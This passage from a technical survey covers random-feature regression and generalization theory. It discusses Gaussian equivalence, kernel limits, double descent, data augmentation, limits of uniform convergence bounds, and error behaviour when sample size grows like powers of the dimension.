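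Hu and Lu replace the N features of one training sample at a time with Gaussian features, until all n samples have been replaced. They show that each step changes the expected minimum of the training objective, which is a sum over samples, by at most order 1/√N, up to logarithms. The n changes add up to at most order √N, again up to logarithms, whereas the minimum is of order N, so in the limit the training error is the same for the original and Gaussian features.

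To bound a single step, they fit the model without sample k. Adding the sample back raises the minimum by approximately the smallest value over e of

L(e) + (v − e)²/(2c),

where L is the loss, v is the residual of the left-out sample and c is a quadratic form in its features. These are the quantities from the leave-one-out argument in the previous section, and the minimising e is the proximal map P(v). Because the covariances match, c concentrates around the same value for both kinds of feature, so only the distribution of v could differ. Given the coefficients, which do not depend on sample k, its prediction is a sum of N small, weakly dependent terms. Hu and Lu prove a central limit theorem for such sums, according to which the prediction and the linear signal xᵀβ are jointly close to normal. The theorem requires that no single coefficient dominates the sum, which they prove separately.

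The test error requires a further argument because it is not the minimum of the training objective. It depends on the variance of the prediction and on the covariance between the prediction and the signal. Hu and Lu add a small multiple of each quantity to the objective. The derivative of the minimum with respect to either multiplier then equals the corresponding quantity at the fitted coefficients. If the minima agree for all small multipliers, these derivatives agree in the limit, and so do the test errors.

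The proof allows any sufficiently smooth convex loss, including logistic loss, but it requires Gaussian inputs, a strongly convex penalty and an odd activation function with three bounded derivatives. The ReLU is neither odd nor smooth, so the proof does not cover it, but in simulations with d = 200 and n = 600, averaged over 100 trials, ReLU features and their Gaussian replacements gave nearly the same errors. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (2025) studies the case where the number of samples grows like d², in which the equivalence can fail (see "Data for which the Gaussian predictions fail").

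### Infinitely many features

The effect of the remainder is easiest to see when N is much larger than n and d. The ridge solution depends on the features only through their inner products between samples,

K_ij = (1/N) Σ_k h(w_kᵀx_i) h(w_kᵀx_j).

If k(x) is the vector of the same inner products between a new input x and the n training inputs, the prediction is

f(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + (nλ/d)I)⁻¹y.

As N/d grows, each K_ij approaches its average over the random weights. This average is a kernel, a fixed function of the two inputs, and the method becomes kernel ridge regression.

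The earlier calculation for two weight vectors now applies to two inputs of length √d. The variables w_kᵀx_i and w_kᵀx_j have correlation x_iᵀx_j/d, which is of order 1/√d. The off-diagonal entry K_ij is therefore μ0² + μ1²x_iᵀx_j/d, up to an error of order 1/d. On the diagonal the correlation is 1, so K_ii = μ0² + μ1² + μ*². Together,

K ≈ μ0²11ᵀ + μ1²XXᵀ/d + μ*²I,

where 1 is the vector of ones. El Karoui proved in 2010 that kernel matrices of this type are nearly linear at a fixed ratio, as Hu, Lu and Misiakiewicz (2024) recount in *Asymptotics of Random Feature Regression Beyond the Linear Scaling Regime*.

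The first term in K amounts to fitting an intercept. For a new input, k(x) contains only the constant and the linear part, since x is nearly orthogonal to every training input. Substituting these expressions shows that kernel regression makes the same predictions as ridge regression on the original inputs with penalty

(λ + γμ*²)/μ1².

With λ = 0, the penalty is γμ*²/μ1², so the nonlinearity of the activation function acts as a ridge penalty. Mei and Montanari call this effect self-induced regularisation.

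The unpenalised kernel predictor passes through every training response, but its predictions at new inputs are those of a ridge regression that does not fit the training data exactly. Both are possible because the term μ*²I appears only when an input is compared with itself, so it lets the predictor match each training response without affecting predictions elsewhere.

Take the ReLU with n/d = 3, noiseless responses and a linear target with r² = ‖β‖² = 1. The equivalent penalty is 0.091/(3 × 0.25) ≈ 0.12, which gives λ* ≈ 0.17. The ridge formula for identity covariance then gives an excess error of

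0.169²/(1.169² − 1/3) ≈ 0.028.

Ordinary least squares on the inputs would recover β exactly, because there are more samples than input dimensions and no noise. In this example, the nonlinearity only causes shrinkage.

With noise, some shrinkage is useful. The best ridge penalty on the inputs is γσ²/r², so the best λ for the kernel method is

λ = γ(μ1²σ²/r² − μ*²)

if this is positive, and zero otherwise. Zero is best when the signal-to-noise ratio r²/σ² is at least μ1²/μ*², which is about 2.75 for the ReLU. Mei and Montanari found this critical value as a phase transition. Their expression for it contains n/d, but it simplifies to μ1²/μ*², so the critical value is the same for every sample size. They plot ReLU errors at n/d = 10 for two signal-to-noise ratios. At 5, the lowest error occurs as λ goes to zero. At 1/10, it occurs at a positive penalty, which the formula puts at about 0.24.

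Above the critical value, the nonlinearity already imposes a larger penalty than is optimal. A negative λ would then reduce the error further, as it can in linear regression when the implicit penalty is too large.

### The formula for finitely many features

Mei and Montanari calculate the error for any fixed ratios of N, n and d. In their theorem, the inputs and weight vectors have uniformly random directions, and λ is positive and fixed. The activation function needs a derivative almost everywhere and must not grow faster than exponentially, which allows the ReLU and the sigmoid. The constants μ0, μ1 and μ* must all be nonzero. The target is a constant plus a linear function xᵀβ plus a random nonlinear function with variance ω². The excess error then converges to

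r²B + (σ² + ω²)V + ω²,

where B and V depend only on N/d, n/d, μ1²/μ*² and λ/μ*².

The regression does not learn the nonlinear part of the target, so the full variance ω² of that part remains as error, for the same reason that the remainders of the features behave like noise. The nonlinear part also disturbs the estimation of the linear part as much as response noise with variance ω² would. Learning nonlinear functions takes more samples and features than a fixed multiple of d (see "Other growth rates and dimension-free formulas").

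Simulations with ReLU features, d = 100 and n = 300 confirm this. The three targets were x₁ with noise of variance 0.5, x₁ + (x₁² − 1)/2 without noise, and x₁ + x₁x₂/√2 without noise. The noise or nonlinear part has variance 0.5 in each case, so the formula predicts the same squared error for a new response, including its noise. The simulated errors were very close to one another and to the prediction. The last two targets are fixed functions, which the theorem does not cover.

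Mei and Montanari write the error as a combination of traces, and these traces as derivatives of the log-determinant of a matrix with N + n rows. The matrix's off-diagonal blocks contain the features, so removing one row removes either a feature or a sample. The leave-one-out argument needs an extra step, because a removed weight vector affects one entry for every sample. They split every other weight vector and every input into a component along the removed vector and a component orthogonal to it. The component along the removed vector accounts for most of the dependence, and they treat it explicitly.

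This gives two coupled equations, one from removing a feature and one from removing a sample. They combine into a single equation for the effective regularisation λ*. Let

F = d/(1 + λ*) + dμ*²/(μ1²λ*).

Then λ* is the positive solution of

λ/(μ1²λ*) = (1 − F/N)(1 − F/n)

for which F is smaller than both N and n. As in linear regression with identity covariance, the average fit retains the fraction 1/(1 + λ*) of β. The number F is the effective number of fitted coefficients, meaning the trace of the matrix that turns the training responses into fitted values. Its first term counts the linear directions and is at most d, while its second term counts what the regression spends on the remainders. As N goes to infinity, the factor 1 − F/N disappears, and the equation becomes the one for ridge regression with penalty (λ + γμ*²)/μ1².

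The equation is symmetric in N and n, so a shortage of features shrinks the average fit exactly as a shortage of samples does. *Implicit Regularization of Random Feature Models* (2020) describes the same effect for a fixed set of training inputs. The average predictor over random draws of the features is close to kernel ridge regression with a larger penalty λ̃. In a suitable normalisation, this penalty solves

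N(1 − λ/λ̃) = Σ_i s_i/(s_i + λ̃),

where the s_i are the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix. This is the equation for λ* from "Exact limits from quadratic forms", with features in place of samples and the kernel matrix in place of Σ. If N < n, λ̃ stays positive as λ goes to zero.

*Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression* (Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz, 2024) proves a more general approximation with error bounds at finite sizes. The approximation depends only on the eigenvalues of the feature map and holds for features whose quadratic forms concentrate.

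### Why the bias also peaks

When λ goes to zero, F approaches the smaller of N and n, and the error formula becomes much simpler. Let A = r²λ*/(1 + λ*).

Suppose first that N < n. With unlimited data, the best combination of the N features would have an error of A + ω². For Gaussian features, the part of the target that they cannot express is independent of them, so it acts like additional response noise. Least squares with N coefficients adds N/(n − N) times the total noise variance, which gives

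excess error = A + ω² + (N/(n − N))(A + ω² + σ²).

For a linear target, the noise contributes σ²N/(n − N) and the signal contributes nA/(n − N). These terms match the zero-penalty formulas in *The φ Curve* (2025).

For N > n, Mei and Montanari's formula simplifies to

excess error = (kernel error) + (n/(N − n))(A + ω² + σ²),

where the kernel error is the limit as N goes to infinity. Since F = n for every N above n, λ* no longer depends on N. The average over random draws of the features is then the unpenalised kernel predictor, and the second term is the error due to drawing only N features.

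Both expressions diverge at N = n, even if the target is linear and the responses have no noise. In linear regression with no missing inputs, only the variance diverges there. With N random features, however, part of a linear target is always missing, so the bias peaks along with the variance. Both fall as N increases beyond n.

(Mei and Montanari average only over the response noise when they define the bias, so it includes the error caused by an unlucky draw of features or inputs. Under a definition that averages over these as well, the bias would not peak.)

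For the ReLU with n/d = 3, a linear target with r² = 1 and no penalty, the formulas give:

| N/n | λ* | Excess error, no noise | Excess error, noise variance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.22 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 1.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 1.63 | 6.13 |
| 1.1 | 0.17 | 1.48 | 6.64 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.044 | 0.26 |
| infinite | 0.17 | 0.028 | 0.19 |

Without noise, the best model below the threshold has about half as many features as samples and an error of 0.62. A model with twice as many features as samples has an error of 0.17, and the error keeps falling as N grows. Mei and Montanari simulated this noiseless case for several dimensions, with 20 repetitions each and a penalty of 10⁻⁸ for numerical stability, and report excellent agreement with the theory.

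The error approaches the kernel limit slowly. In the noiseless example, it comes within 10% of the limit only when N is about 53 times n, and with noise variance 0.5 the factor is about 35. Hu and colleagues contrast this need for many more features than samples with a 2017 result that roughly √n features suffice to match kernel ridge regression. The earlier result keeps d fixed, assumes a smoother class of targets and compares errors only up to a constant factor.

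More features do not always help. In the same setting, the unpenalised kernel predictor has an excess error of about 0.03 + 0.32σ². Once σ² exceeds about 3, this is worse than always predicting zero, and the best number of features without a penalty is zero. Hu and colleagues likewise note that if the penalty is too small, the error can be lowest with far fewer features than samples.

### Penalties near the threshold

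A small penalty removes the divergence. In the noiseless ReLU example with N = n, the formula gives an error of 0.58 at λ = 0.001 and 0.28 at λ = 0.01. With very many features, however, λ = 0.01 raises the error from 0.028 to 0.042. With a noise variance of 0.5, the signal-to-noise ratio is 2, below the critical value of 2.75. The best penalty for very large N is then 0.011, but it lowers the error only from 0.189 to 0.186, because the nonlinearity already provides most of the shrinkage.

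When Mei and Montanari choose the best λ for each N, the predicted error falls steadily as N grows and the peak disappears. They find this by evaluating the formula and do not prove it in general. In their plots for linear targets and ReLU features, the lowest error over both N and λ always occurs as N goes to infinity.

They also track the penalty term (N/d)‖a‖² for d = 100, n = 300 and λ = 0.001. It rises until N = n, then falls and levels off, while the training error decreases throughout. Beyond this threshold, adding features thus allows a fit with smaller coefficients, as adding inputs does in linear regression, so the length of the coefficient vector predicts the test error better than the number of parameters does. Hu and colleagues find that the double-descent curve becomes U-shaped again when the error is plotted against this length instead of N.

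### The order of the limits

The zero-penalty results come from letting n, d and N go to infinity at positive λ, then letting λ go to zero. The minimum-norm interpolator of an actual data set is obtained by letting λ go to zero at finite n, d and N, so its asymptotic error involves the same limits in the opposite order. Mei and Montanari conjectured that both orders give the same error. In March 2024, Hu and colleagues still left the question to future work, both for this regime and for regimes where n and N grow faster.

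In linear regression, the corresponding proof relies on bounding the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of Σ̂ away from zero. A proof for random features would need a similar bound for the feature matrix, whose entries are nonlinear functions of shared inputs and weights. Until someone proves that the limits can be exchanged, the theorem describes predictors with a very small fixed penalty. Their training error is nearly zero, and simulations with a penalty of 10⁻⁸ match the formula, so the missing proof is unlikely to matter in practice.

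### Data augmentation

Neural networks often train on randomly modified copies of the data, such as rotated images, as well as on the originals. The formulas so far are for independent samples, but a copy depends on its original. *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation* (Morisset, Durmus and Hardy, 2026) extends the fixed-ratio analysis to augmented data. The extension covers any feature map that stretches distances by at most a bounded factor, including the frozen layers of a deeper network.

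Consider training on all possible copies of a sample, weighted by their probabilities. Let m_i be the mean of the feature vector over the copies of sample i, and let Λ_i be its covariance. If the copies keep the original response, the average squared error over them is

(y_i − aᵀm_i)² + aᵀΛ_i a.

Augmentation therefore replaces the features with their averages and adds the penalty aᵀΛa, where Λ is the average of the matrices Λ_i. Adding independent noise of variance v to every feature gives Λ = vI, so the penalty is an ordinary ridge penalty. For a linear model on inputs with variance 1, setting each input to zero with probability 0.2 makes the averages 0.8 times the original inputs and adds a penalty of about 0.16‖a‖². Other schemes put a larger penalty on directions along which the copies vary more.

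Morisset and colleagues fit a weighted combination of the original and augmented errors, plus a ridge penalty. Each sample contributes two dependent vectors, its original features and their average over the augmented copies, so the leave-one-out argument removes both together. The scalar q in the resolvent argument becomes a 2 × 2 matrix. The formula depends only on population quantities of the original data and the means and covariances of the augmentation. It has explicit error bounds in terms of n and λ, and it also applies if the augmentation changes the response or introduces a systematic error.

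In their experiments with Gaussian data, the formula was accurate across a range of dimensions, ratios and penalties. Augmentation often reduced the variance substantially. Stronger augmentation usually increases the bias when the features can express the target exactly, but it did not always do so when they could not.

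## Bounds that hold for all predictors at once

The formulas in the last three sections each describe one estimator. Learning theory more often relies on uniform convergence, a bound on the gap between training and test error that holds for every predictor in a class at once. If the class contains the fitted predictor, its test error is at most its training error plus the bound. This argument requires no formula for the fit and still works if the software stops short of the exact minimum.

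For a class of M predictors and a bounded loss, the union bound gives a gap of order √(log M/n). For infinite classes, a measure of complexity replaces log M. A common choice is Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best predictor in the class correlates on average with random signs s₁, …, s_n attached to the training inputs. For the linear predictors xᵀb with ‖b‖ ≤ B, it equals

(B/n) E‖s₁x₁ + … + s_n x_n‖ ≤ √(B² Tr Σ/n).

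The bound is again the square root of a complexity divided by n, but the complexity is now B² Tr Σ. When the covariance is the identity, the bound is B√(d/n). The net argument for the sample covariance gives a bound of the same order, because the net has 9^d points and the logarithm of that number is proportional to d.

### From directions to predictors

In the linear model, write train(b) = ‖y − Xb‖²/n and test(b) = σ² + (b − β)ᵀΣ(b − β), which includes the noise in a new response. Substituting y = Xβ + ε gives

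test(b) − train(b) = (b − β)ᵀ(Σ − Σ̂)(b − β) + (2/n) εᵀX(b − β) + σ² − ‖ε‖²/n.

The last two terms nearly cancel. Because of the first term, bounding the gap for all b is the same kind of problem as bounding the error of Σ̂ in all directions. For identity covariance and all b within distance B of β, the largest value of this term is B²(1 − s_min), where s_min is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ̂, and its largest absolute value is B²‖Σ̂ − I‖. At γ = 1/2, these two values approach 0.91B² and 1.91B² as n grows, rather than zero.

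The two numbers differ because the first belongs to a one-sided bound, which limits only how far the test error can exceed the training error and is enough for a performance guarantee. A two-sided bound also limits how far the test error can fall below the training error.

A constant bound can be tight. With identity covariance, all predictors at distance B from β have the same test error, σ² + B², and least squares has the smallest training error of any predictor. Least squares therefore has the largest gap between test and training error in the smallest ball around β that contains it. At γ = 1/2 and σ² = 1, its training error is 0.5 and its test error is 2, so the best uniform bound over that ball is 1.5, the gap for least squares. In practice β is unknown, so analysts use balls around zero. These must contain the fitted predictor, and for interpolators of noisy data the required size can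 grow with n.

### Three exact limits for random features

For random-feature regression, Yang, Bai and Mei (2021), in *Exact Gap between Generalization Error and Uniform Convergence in Random Feature Models*, calculate how much a uniform bound loses. Their inputs lie on a sphere, the target is linear, and the coefficient vector a has squared norm (N/d)‖a‖². They find the limits of three quantities:

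- the largest one-sided gap over all predictors with squared norm at most A;
- the largest test error among the interpolators in the same ball;
- the test error of the minimum-norm interpolator.

In their plots, A is 1.5 times the squared norm of the minimum-norm interpolator. Each quantity is then at least as large as the next.

Both maximisations involve quadratic functions and a single quadratic constraint, the limit on the norm, so a Lagrange multiplier solves them exactly even when the objective is not concave. The solution reduces to derivatives of a log-determinant, as in Mei and Montanari's calculation of the test error. The theorem assumes, without proof, that certain random matrices stay well conditioned and that limits and derivatives can be exchanged. It also requires an activation function with two continuous derivatives, although the plots use the ReLU. The authors compared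 the first two limits with finite-sample simulations on noiseless data, using N = 500 ReLU features, n = 300 samples and d = 200 inputs, and averaged over 20 runs.

They then let N/d go to infinity and examined how the limits change as n/d becomes large. The exponents below come from straight-line fits to exact formulas on logarithmic axes. The fits have no sampling error, but nobody has derived the exponents from the formulas in that paper.

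| Quantity | Power of n/d without noise | Power of n/d with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Squared norm needed to interpolate | 0 | 1 |
| Largest gap in the ball | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| Worst interpolator in the ball, excess error | −1 | 0 |
| Minimum-norm interpolator, excess error | −2 | −1 |

Without noise, all three error measures go to zero, but the uniform bounds do so too slowly. With noise, the bound over the whole ball diverges even though the actual excess error goes to zero.

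The kernel approximation from "Random-feature regression" explains these exponents. When the activation function has mean zero, the smallest squared norm that fits the responses is yᵀK⁻¹y/d, with K ≈ μ1²XXᵀ/d + μ*²I. The matrix XXᵀ has rank d, so for large n/d most of the noise lies in directions where K has the eigenvalue μ*². The squared norm is therefore approximately

r²/μ1² + (σ²/μ*²)(n/d).

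For a centred ReLU with r² = 1 and σ² = 0.1, this is about 4 + 1.1n/d. A fixed norm is enough for the signal, but each additional noisy response increases the norm required to fit the sample exactly.

Yang and colleagues find that the largest gap in a ball scales like A√(d/n). It therefore scales like (n/d)^(−1/2) when A is fixed and like (n/d)^(1/2) when A is proportional to n/d. Classical complexity bounds also give the correct order for the largest gap, but the predictor with that gap is very different from the fitted one.

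The worst interpolator changes the linear part of the prediction by a vector v without changing any fitted value, so the nonlinear remainders must cancel Xv at all n inputs. This takes a squared norm of about (n/d)‖v‖²/μ*². With noise, a ball with 50% more squared norm than necessary leaves about 0.5σ²(n/d)/μ*² for this cancellation, so ‖v‖² can reach 0.5σ² at any sample size. The constant excess error in the table comes entirely from this fixed 50% allowance. With no allowance, the ball contains only the minimum-norm interpolator, and the bound equals its test error. With the allowance but no noise, the same calculation gives about 0.18d/n for the ReLU.

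The last row follows from the equivalent ridge penalty, which is proportional to d/n. This penalty produces a bias of order (d/n)² and a variance close to σ²d/n.

The uniform bounds reflect the benefit of additional features. With n/d = 1.5 and a noise variance of 0.1, the bounds and the actual error approach their infinite-feature limits at the rate d/N.

### Reversing the noise in the inputs

A natural response to a diverging bound is to choose a smaller class of predictors. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, use the smallest class that still gives a guarantee about the algorithm's output. They choose a collection of data sets that has probability at least 1 − δ and keep only the predictors that the algorithm produces on those data sets. They then bound the absolute difference between training and test error for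 every retained predictor on every data set in the collection.

The main example is a linear classifier for labels y = ±1. Each input has a signal part 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n, and a noise part z of D normal coordinates with variance 32/D. One gradient step from zero on n training examples gives the weights 2nu for the signal and y₁z₁ + … + y_n z_n for the noise. The score of an input is its inner product with these weights, and the classifier is correct if the score has the same sign as y.

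The signal adds 4 to the product of y and the score for every input. On a training input, the noise part adds about 32, because z_i appears in the weights and has a squared length of about 32. On a new input, the noise adds a random amount with standard deviation 32√(n/D). With D = 1,000n, this standard deviation is about 1, so the classifier misclassifies roughly 0.004% of new inputs.

Reversing the sign of every noise vector in the training set gives an equally probable data set, but the classifier trained on the original scores about 4 − 32 = −28 on each new point and gets them all wrong. If δ ≤ 1/4, any allowed collection contains many data sets together with their reversed versions. The two-sided bound is therefore close to 1, even though every retained classifier has a negligible test error. The theorem requires D to grow at least like n log n, slightly faster than in the proportional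 regime.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a trained network. The two classes lay on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions, and the network had two layers with 100,000 hidden units. Its test error fell like 1/√n between about 4,000 and 65,000 samples. But when they moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label accordingly, the network misclassified all of them. In a separate experiment on handwritten digits, the test error of a five-layer network fell like n^(−0.43), while published norm-based bounds grew at least as fast as n^(0.68). That network was trained on one example at a time, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

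These constructions rule out only two-sided bounds, as Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge. The classifier's error on the reversed data is far higher than its test error, which doesn't violate a one-sided bound because such a bound limits only how far test error can exceed error on the sample. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, add that the argument cannot be extended to one-sided bounds. If an algorithm's test error converges to the noise variance, the class of predictors with nearly that test error always satisfies a sufficient one-sided bound. Nagarajan and Kolter had already argued that existing proof techniques are in effect two-sided.

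The same reversal works for regression. Suppose the responses y are pure noise and a linear predictor b interpolates them when the sign of every input is flipped, so that −Xb = y. On the original data, b predicts −y, and its mean squared error is about 4σ². If its test error is close to σ², the two-sided gap between training and test error is about 3σ². Zhou and colleagues prove this lower bound for many interpolation methods in a model with a few informative inputs and a very large number of weak, irrelevant ones.

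The result of Yang and colleagues is narrower because it covers only norm balls, but stronger because it shows that a one-sided gap diverges. In their noisy setting, even a perfect one-sided analysis of the norm ball would not explain why the interpolator predicts well.

### Repeated inputs

Another approach would be to calculate a guarantee from the fitted coefficients, for example from their norm. *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* (Bartlett and Long, 2020) considers all bounds on the excess error that depend only on the fitted predictor, the sample size and the confidence level, whether or not they come from uniform convergence. Each bound must hold for every distribution with sufficiently light sub-Gaussian tails, and it may not grow by more than a constant factor when the sample size at most doubles.

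Two different situations can produce the same fitted predictors. In the first, the inputs are normally distributed in about n² dimensions, with substantial variance in one direction and very little in the others. The minimum-norm interpolator then has an excess error of at most order 1/√n.

The second situation starts with 2n inputs drawn from the same normal distribution. All training and test inputs then come from this list with equal probability. The training set has a random size with mean 2n log 2 ≈ 1.39n and contains n distinct inputs on average, many of which occur more than once. The minimum-norm fit depends on repeated inputs only through the average of their responses. After this averaging, the data have the same distribution as a sample of similar size from the first situation, where each response is an average of a random number of noisy values.

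But the test errors are very different. In the second situation, about 35% of the possible inputs occur exactly once in training. The interpolator reproduces their noisy responses, so these inputs alone contribute about 0.35σ² to the excess error. A valid bound must therefore be at least a constant in this situation, and it gives the same constant in the first, where the true excess error vanishes. Bartlett and Long show that this happens with probability at least 1/2 for most sample sizes.

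This also excludes one-sided bounds, but only those that depend solely on the three permitted quantities. A bound that also uses the training error is not excluded, because that error is zero in the first situation and about 0.28σ² in the second, where no predictor can match different responses to the same input. A bound that applies only to normal inputs is not excluded either, since it need not hold for the finite list.

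### Restricting the class to interpolators

Zhou and colleagues proposed taking the maximum only over predictors with both low norm and zero training error, the second quantity that Yang and colleagues later calculated. Learning theorists have long used this restriction for noiseless data. In Zhou and colleagues' model with irrelevant inputs, the worst interpolator with norm at most α times the minimum has a limiting test error of α²σ², so an interpolator whose norm is 10% above the minimum has a test error of at most 1.21σ². This agrees with the calculation for random features, where a squared norm 1.5 times the minimum allows a test error of 1.5σ².

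Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, prove a general bound of this kind for normal inputs. It uses the Gaussian width of a set, which is the average over standard normal vectors g of the largest |gᵀs| among its members s. If 𝒦 is the class of coefficient vectors and W is the width of the set of all Σ^(1/2)b with b in 𝒦, every interpolator in 𝒦 satisfies, up to lower-order terms,

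test(b) ≤ W²/n.

For a ball of radius B, this is at most B² Tr Σ/n.

The proof applies Gaussian min-max comparison, introduced in "Logistic and robust regression". Let v = Σ^(1/2)(b − β), so that test(b) = σ² + ‖v‖². Interpolation means Zv = ε, where Z is a matrix of independent standard normal variables. The comparison replaces this condition with

‖ε − ‖v‖g‖ ≤ hᵀv,

where g and h are independent standard normal vectors. Since g and ε are nearly orthogonal, the square of the left-hand side is about n(σ² + ‖v‖²), which is n times the test error. The test error is therefore at most about (hᵀv)²/n. Taking the maximum over the class gives W²/n, because the contribution of the fixed vector β is usually negligible.

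The constant in front of W²/n must be 1 for the bound to show that the excess error vanishes. When the variance is spread over many more directions than there are samples, the interpolator needs a squared norm of about σ²n/Tr Σ to fit the noise. The bound is then about σ², whereas a constant of 2 would make it about 2σ². An earlier bound of the same form by Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari had a factor of 200,000 log³ n.

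Koehler and colleagues recover known conditions under which the excess error of interpolation vanishes (see "Other growth rates and dimension-free formulas"). In reply to Bartlett and Long, they point out that the excluded bounds cannot depend on the training error or the noise variance. Their own bound applies only at zero training error and limits the total test error instead of the excess error. It also requires Tr Σ, which cannot be computed from the fitted coefficients.

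At a fixed ratio, the bound for the Euclidean ball is informative but not exact. With identity covariance and γ > 1, the minimum-norm interpolator has squared norm r²/γ + σ²/(γ − 1). Multiplying by d/n = γ gives

r² + σ²γ/(γ − 1),

whereas the true test error is r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²γ/(γ − 1). The bound accounts for the noise exactly but treats the whole signal as lost. For γ = 2, r² = 5 and σ² = 1, it gives 7 instead of 4.5.

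### Exact errors from a uniform bound

A refinement removes this discrepancy and covers predictors that do not interpolate. For normal inputs, Zhou, Koehler and colleagues (2021), in *Optimistic Rates*, prove that, up to lower-order terms, all b satisfy

√test(b) ≤ √train(b) + F(b)/√n,

where F(b) is any function that with high probability exceeds xᵀ(b − β) for all b at once, with x a new input. Using the Gaussian width for F(b) gives the earlier result when the training error is zero. But F may also depend on the predictor's own excess error.

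For least squares with d < n, let e be the excess error of b. Since xᵀ(b − β) is at most √e times the length of a standard normal vector with d coordinates, we can take F(b) ≈ √(de). The inequality becomes

√(σ² + e) ≤ √train(b) + √(γe).

Squaring it gives a quadratic inequality in √e:

(1 − γ)e − 2√(γ train(b)) √e + σ² − train(b) ≤ 0.

The training error of least squares is close to σ²(1 − γ). At this value the quadratic has a double root, so e = σ²γ/(1 − γ) is the only excess error that satisfies the inequality. This is the exact proportional limit, obtained without a resolvent. For larger training errors, the inequality allows a range of values for e.

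For d > n and identity covariance, a similar choice of F restricts the test error of each interpolator to an interval that depends on the interpolator's norm. At the norm of the minimum-norm interpolator, the interval shrinks to the exact limit, but one still has to calculate that norm separately.

Covering all predictors at once makes the bounds less precise at finite n. For least squares, the uniform argument determines the test error only to within order n^(−1/4), while the test error actually fluctuates by order n^(−1/2) when the ratio of dimension to sample size is fixed. *Optimistic Rates* shows that no argument based only on the size of the training error can generally do better, because some estimators have a training error indistinguishable from that of least squares but converge more slowly. The proofs also assume normal inputs. Koehler and colleagues expect similar bounds to hold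 more broadly, but leave non-normal inputs and deep neural networks open.

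## Other growth rates and dimension-free formulas

At a fixed ratio of sample size to input dimension d, random features learn only the linear part of the target. Learning a general quadratic function, which has roughly d²/2 coefficients, takes on the order of d² samples.

### Learning one degree at a time

Hu and colleagues let n and N grow like any powers of d. Their inputs have length √d and uniformly random directions. Under this distribution, every function splits into uncorrelated parts of degree 0, 1, 2 and so on. The degree-ℓ part is a polynomial of degree ℓ that is uncorrelated with all polynomials of lower degree. About d^ℓ/ℓ! such polynomials are linearly independent. For d = 100, there are 100 linear, 5,049 quadratic and 171,600 cubic ones.

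If n and N both lie well above d^ℓ and well below d^(ℓ+1), the regression fully learns the parts of the target up to degree ℓ and none of the higher-degree parts. The smaller of n and N determines this degree, and the error is roughly the larger of the errors with unlimited features and with unlimited data. As n and N grow together, the error falls in steps. Hu and colleagues credit this stepwise decrease to earlier work by Ghorbani, Mei and others, and add the exact error at the steps.

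The effective regularisation λ* explains the steps. Divide the features by √N, so that the penalty λ‖a‖² has the same meaning as in ridge regression, and let N be infinite. If μ_k² is the variance of the degree-k part of a feature, its d^k/k! directions each have variance μ_k²k!/d^k. Like the nonlinear remainder at a fixed ratio, the degrees above ℓ together act as a ridge penalty. The equation for λ* gives

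λ* ≈ λ + μ_{>ℓ}²/n,

where μ_{>ℓ}² is the total variance of the higher-degree parts. For small λ, this is of order 1/n. It lies far below the variance of a degree-ℓ direction, which is of order 1/d^ℓ, and far above that of a degree-(ℓ+1) direction.

At realistic dimensions the steps are not perfectly flat. Suppose that d = 100 and n = 700, and that linear terms account for 50% of the target's variance, quadratic terms for 30% and much higher degrees for 20%. If the features split their variance equally among the same three groups, the formulas for λ = 0 and no noise give an error of 0.55 times the target's variance, compared with the 0.5 predicted by the staircase.

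### A peak at each power

The error can peak near n = d^ℓ/ℓ! as well as at n = N. All degree-ℓ directions have the same variance, so learning them resembles linear regression on d^ℓ/ℓ! inputs with identity covariance, which has its own interpolation threshold. The higher-degree parts of the features keep this peak finite. The table shows the predicted error for d = 100, unlimited features and no explicit penalty. The target has a quadratic part with variance 1 and no higher-degree part, and the noise has variance 0.5.

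| Samples | Higher-degree variance of the features is 1% of their quadratic variance | Higher-degree variance equals quadratic variance |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| 5,000 | 2.31 | 0.53 |
| 10,000 | 0.48 | 0.31 |

In the middle column, doubling the sample from 2,500 to 5,000 more than doubles the error. In the last column, the implicit penalty is strong enough to remove the peak. This kind of peak occurs only if the responses are noisy or the target has a higher-degree part, which acts as noise.

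The peak at n = N, familiar from the fixed-ratio case, has a different cause. The feature matrix becomes square there and has very small singular values. Hu and colleagues simulated this peak with d = 100 and n = 12,500, for features and a target with quadratic and cubic parts. The averages over 100 trials followed the predicted curve, and the error was lowest when N was much larger than n. When n and N both grow like d^1.5, the error is the same for N much smaller than n and N much larger than n, with the peak between them, so additional features bring no lasting benefit.

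The theorem requires a fixed positive penalty added to the sum of squared errors and treats the target's coefficients of degree ℓ and above as random. The activation must have a nonzero component of every degree up to ℓ. The ReLU fails this condition for ℓ ≥ 3 because it has no cubic component, but a shifted ReLU, max(t − c, 0) with c ≠ 0, satisfies it. For squared loss with a ridge penalty, the limits match those of a Gaussian model at every power of d. Other losses can behave differently (see "Data for which the Gaussian predictions fail").

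### Formulas without a growth rate

These results still require the analyst to choose a power of d. Cheng and Montanari remove this choice for ridge regression. They prove that, with high probability, the bias and variance formulas in terms of λ* hold for any d, including infinite d, up to a relative error that goes to zero.

Earlier results bounded the difference between the true error and the formula, which is of little use if the error goes to zero. Suppose the formula gives an excess error that falls like n^(−0.8), as in an example below. At n = 1,000,000 this is about 0.000016, whereas an additive bound of order n^(−1/2) is about 0.001. The true error could then be anywhere from zero to about sixty times the formula's value, so the additive bound cannot establish the exponent 0.8. A relative bound can establish it because the allowed difference shrinks in proportion to the error.

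The theorem has conditions on the inputs, the coefficients and the penalty:

- The inputs have the form Σ^(1/2)z, where z has independent sub-Gaussian coordinates or satisfies convex concentration, and Tr Σ is finite.
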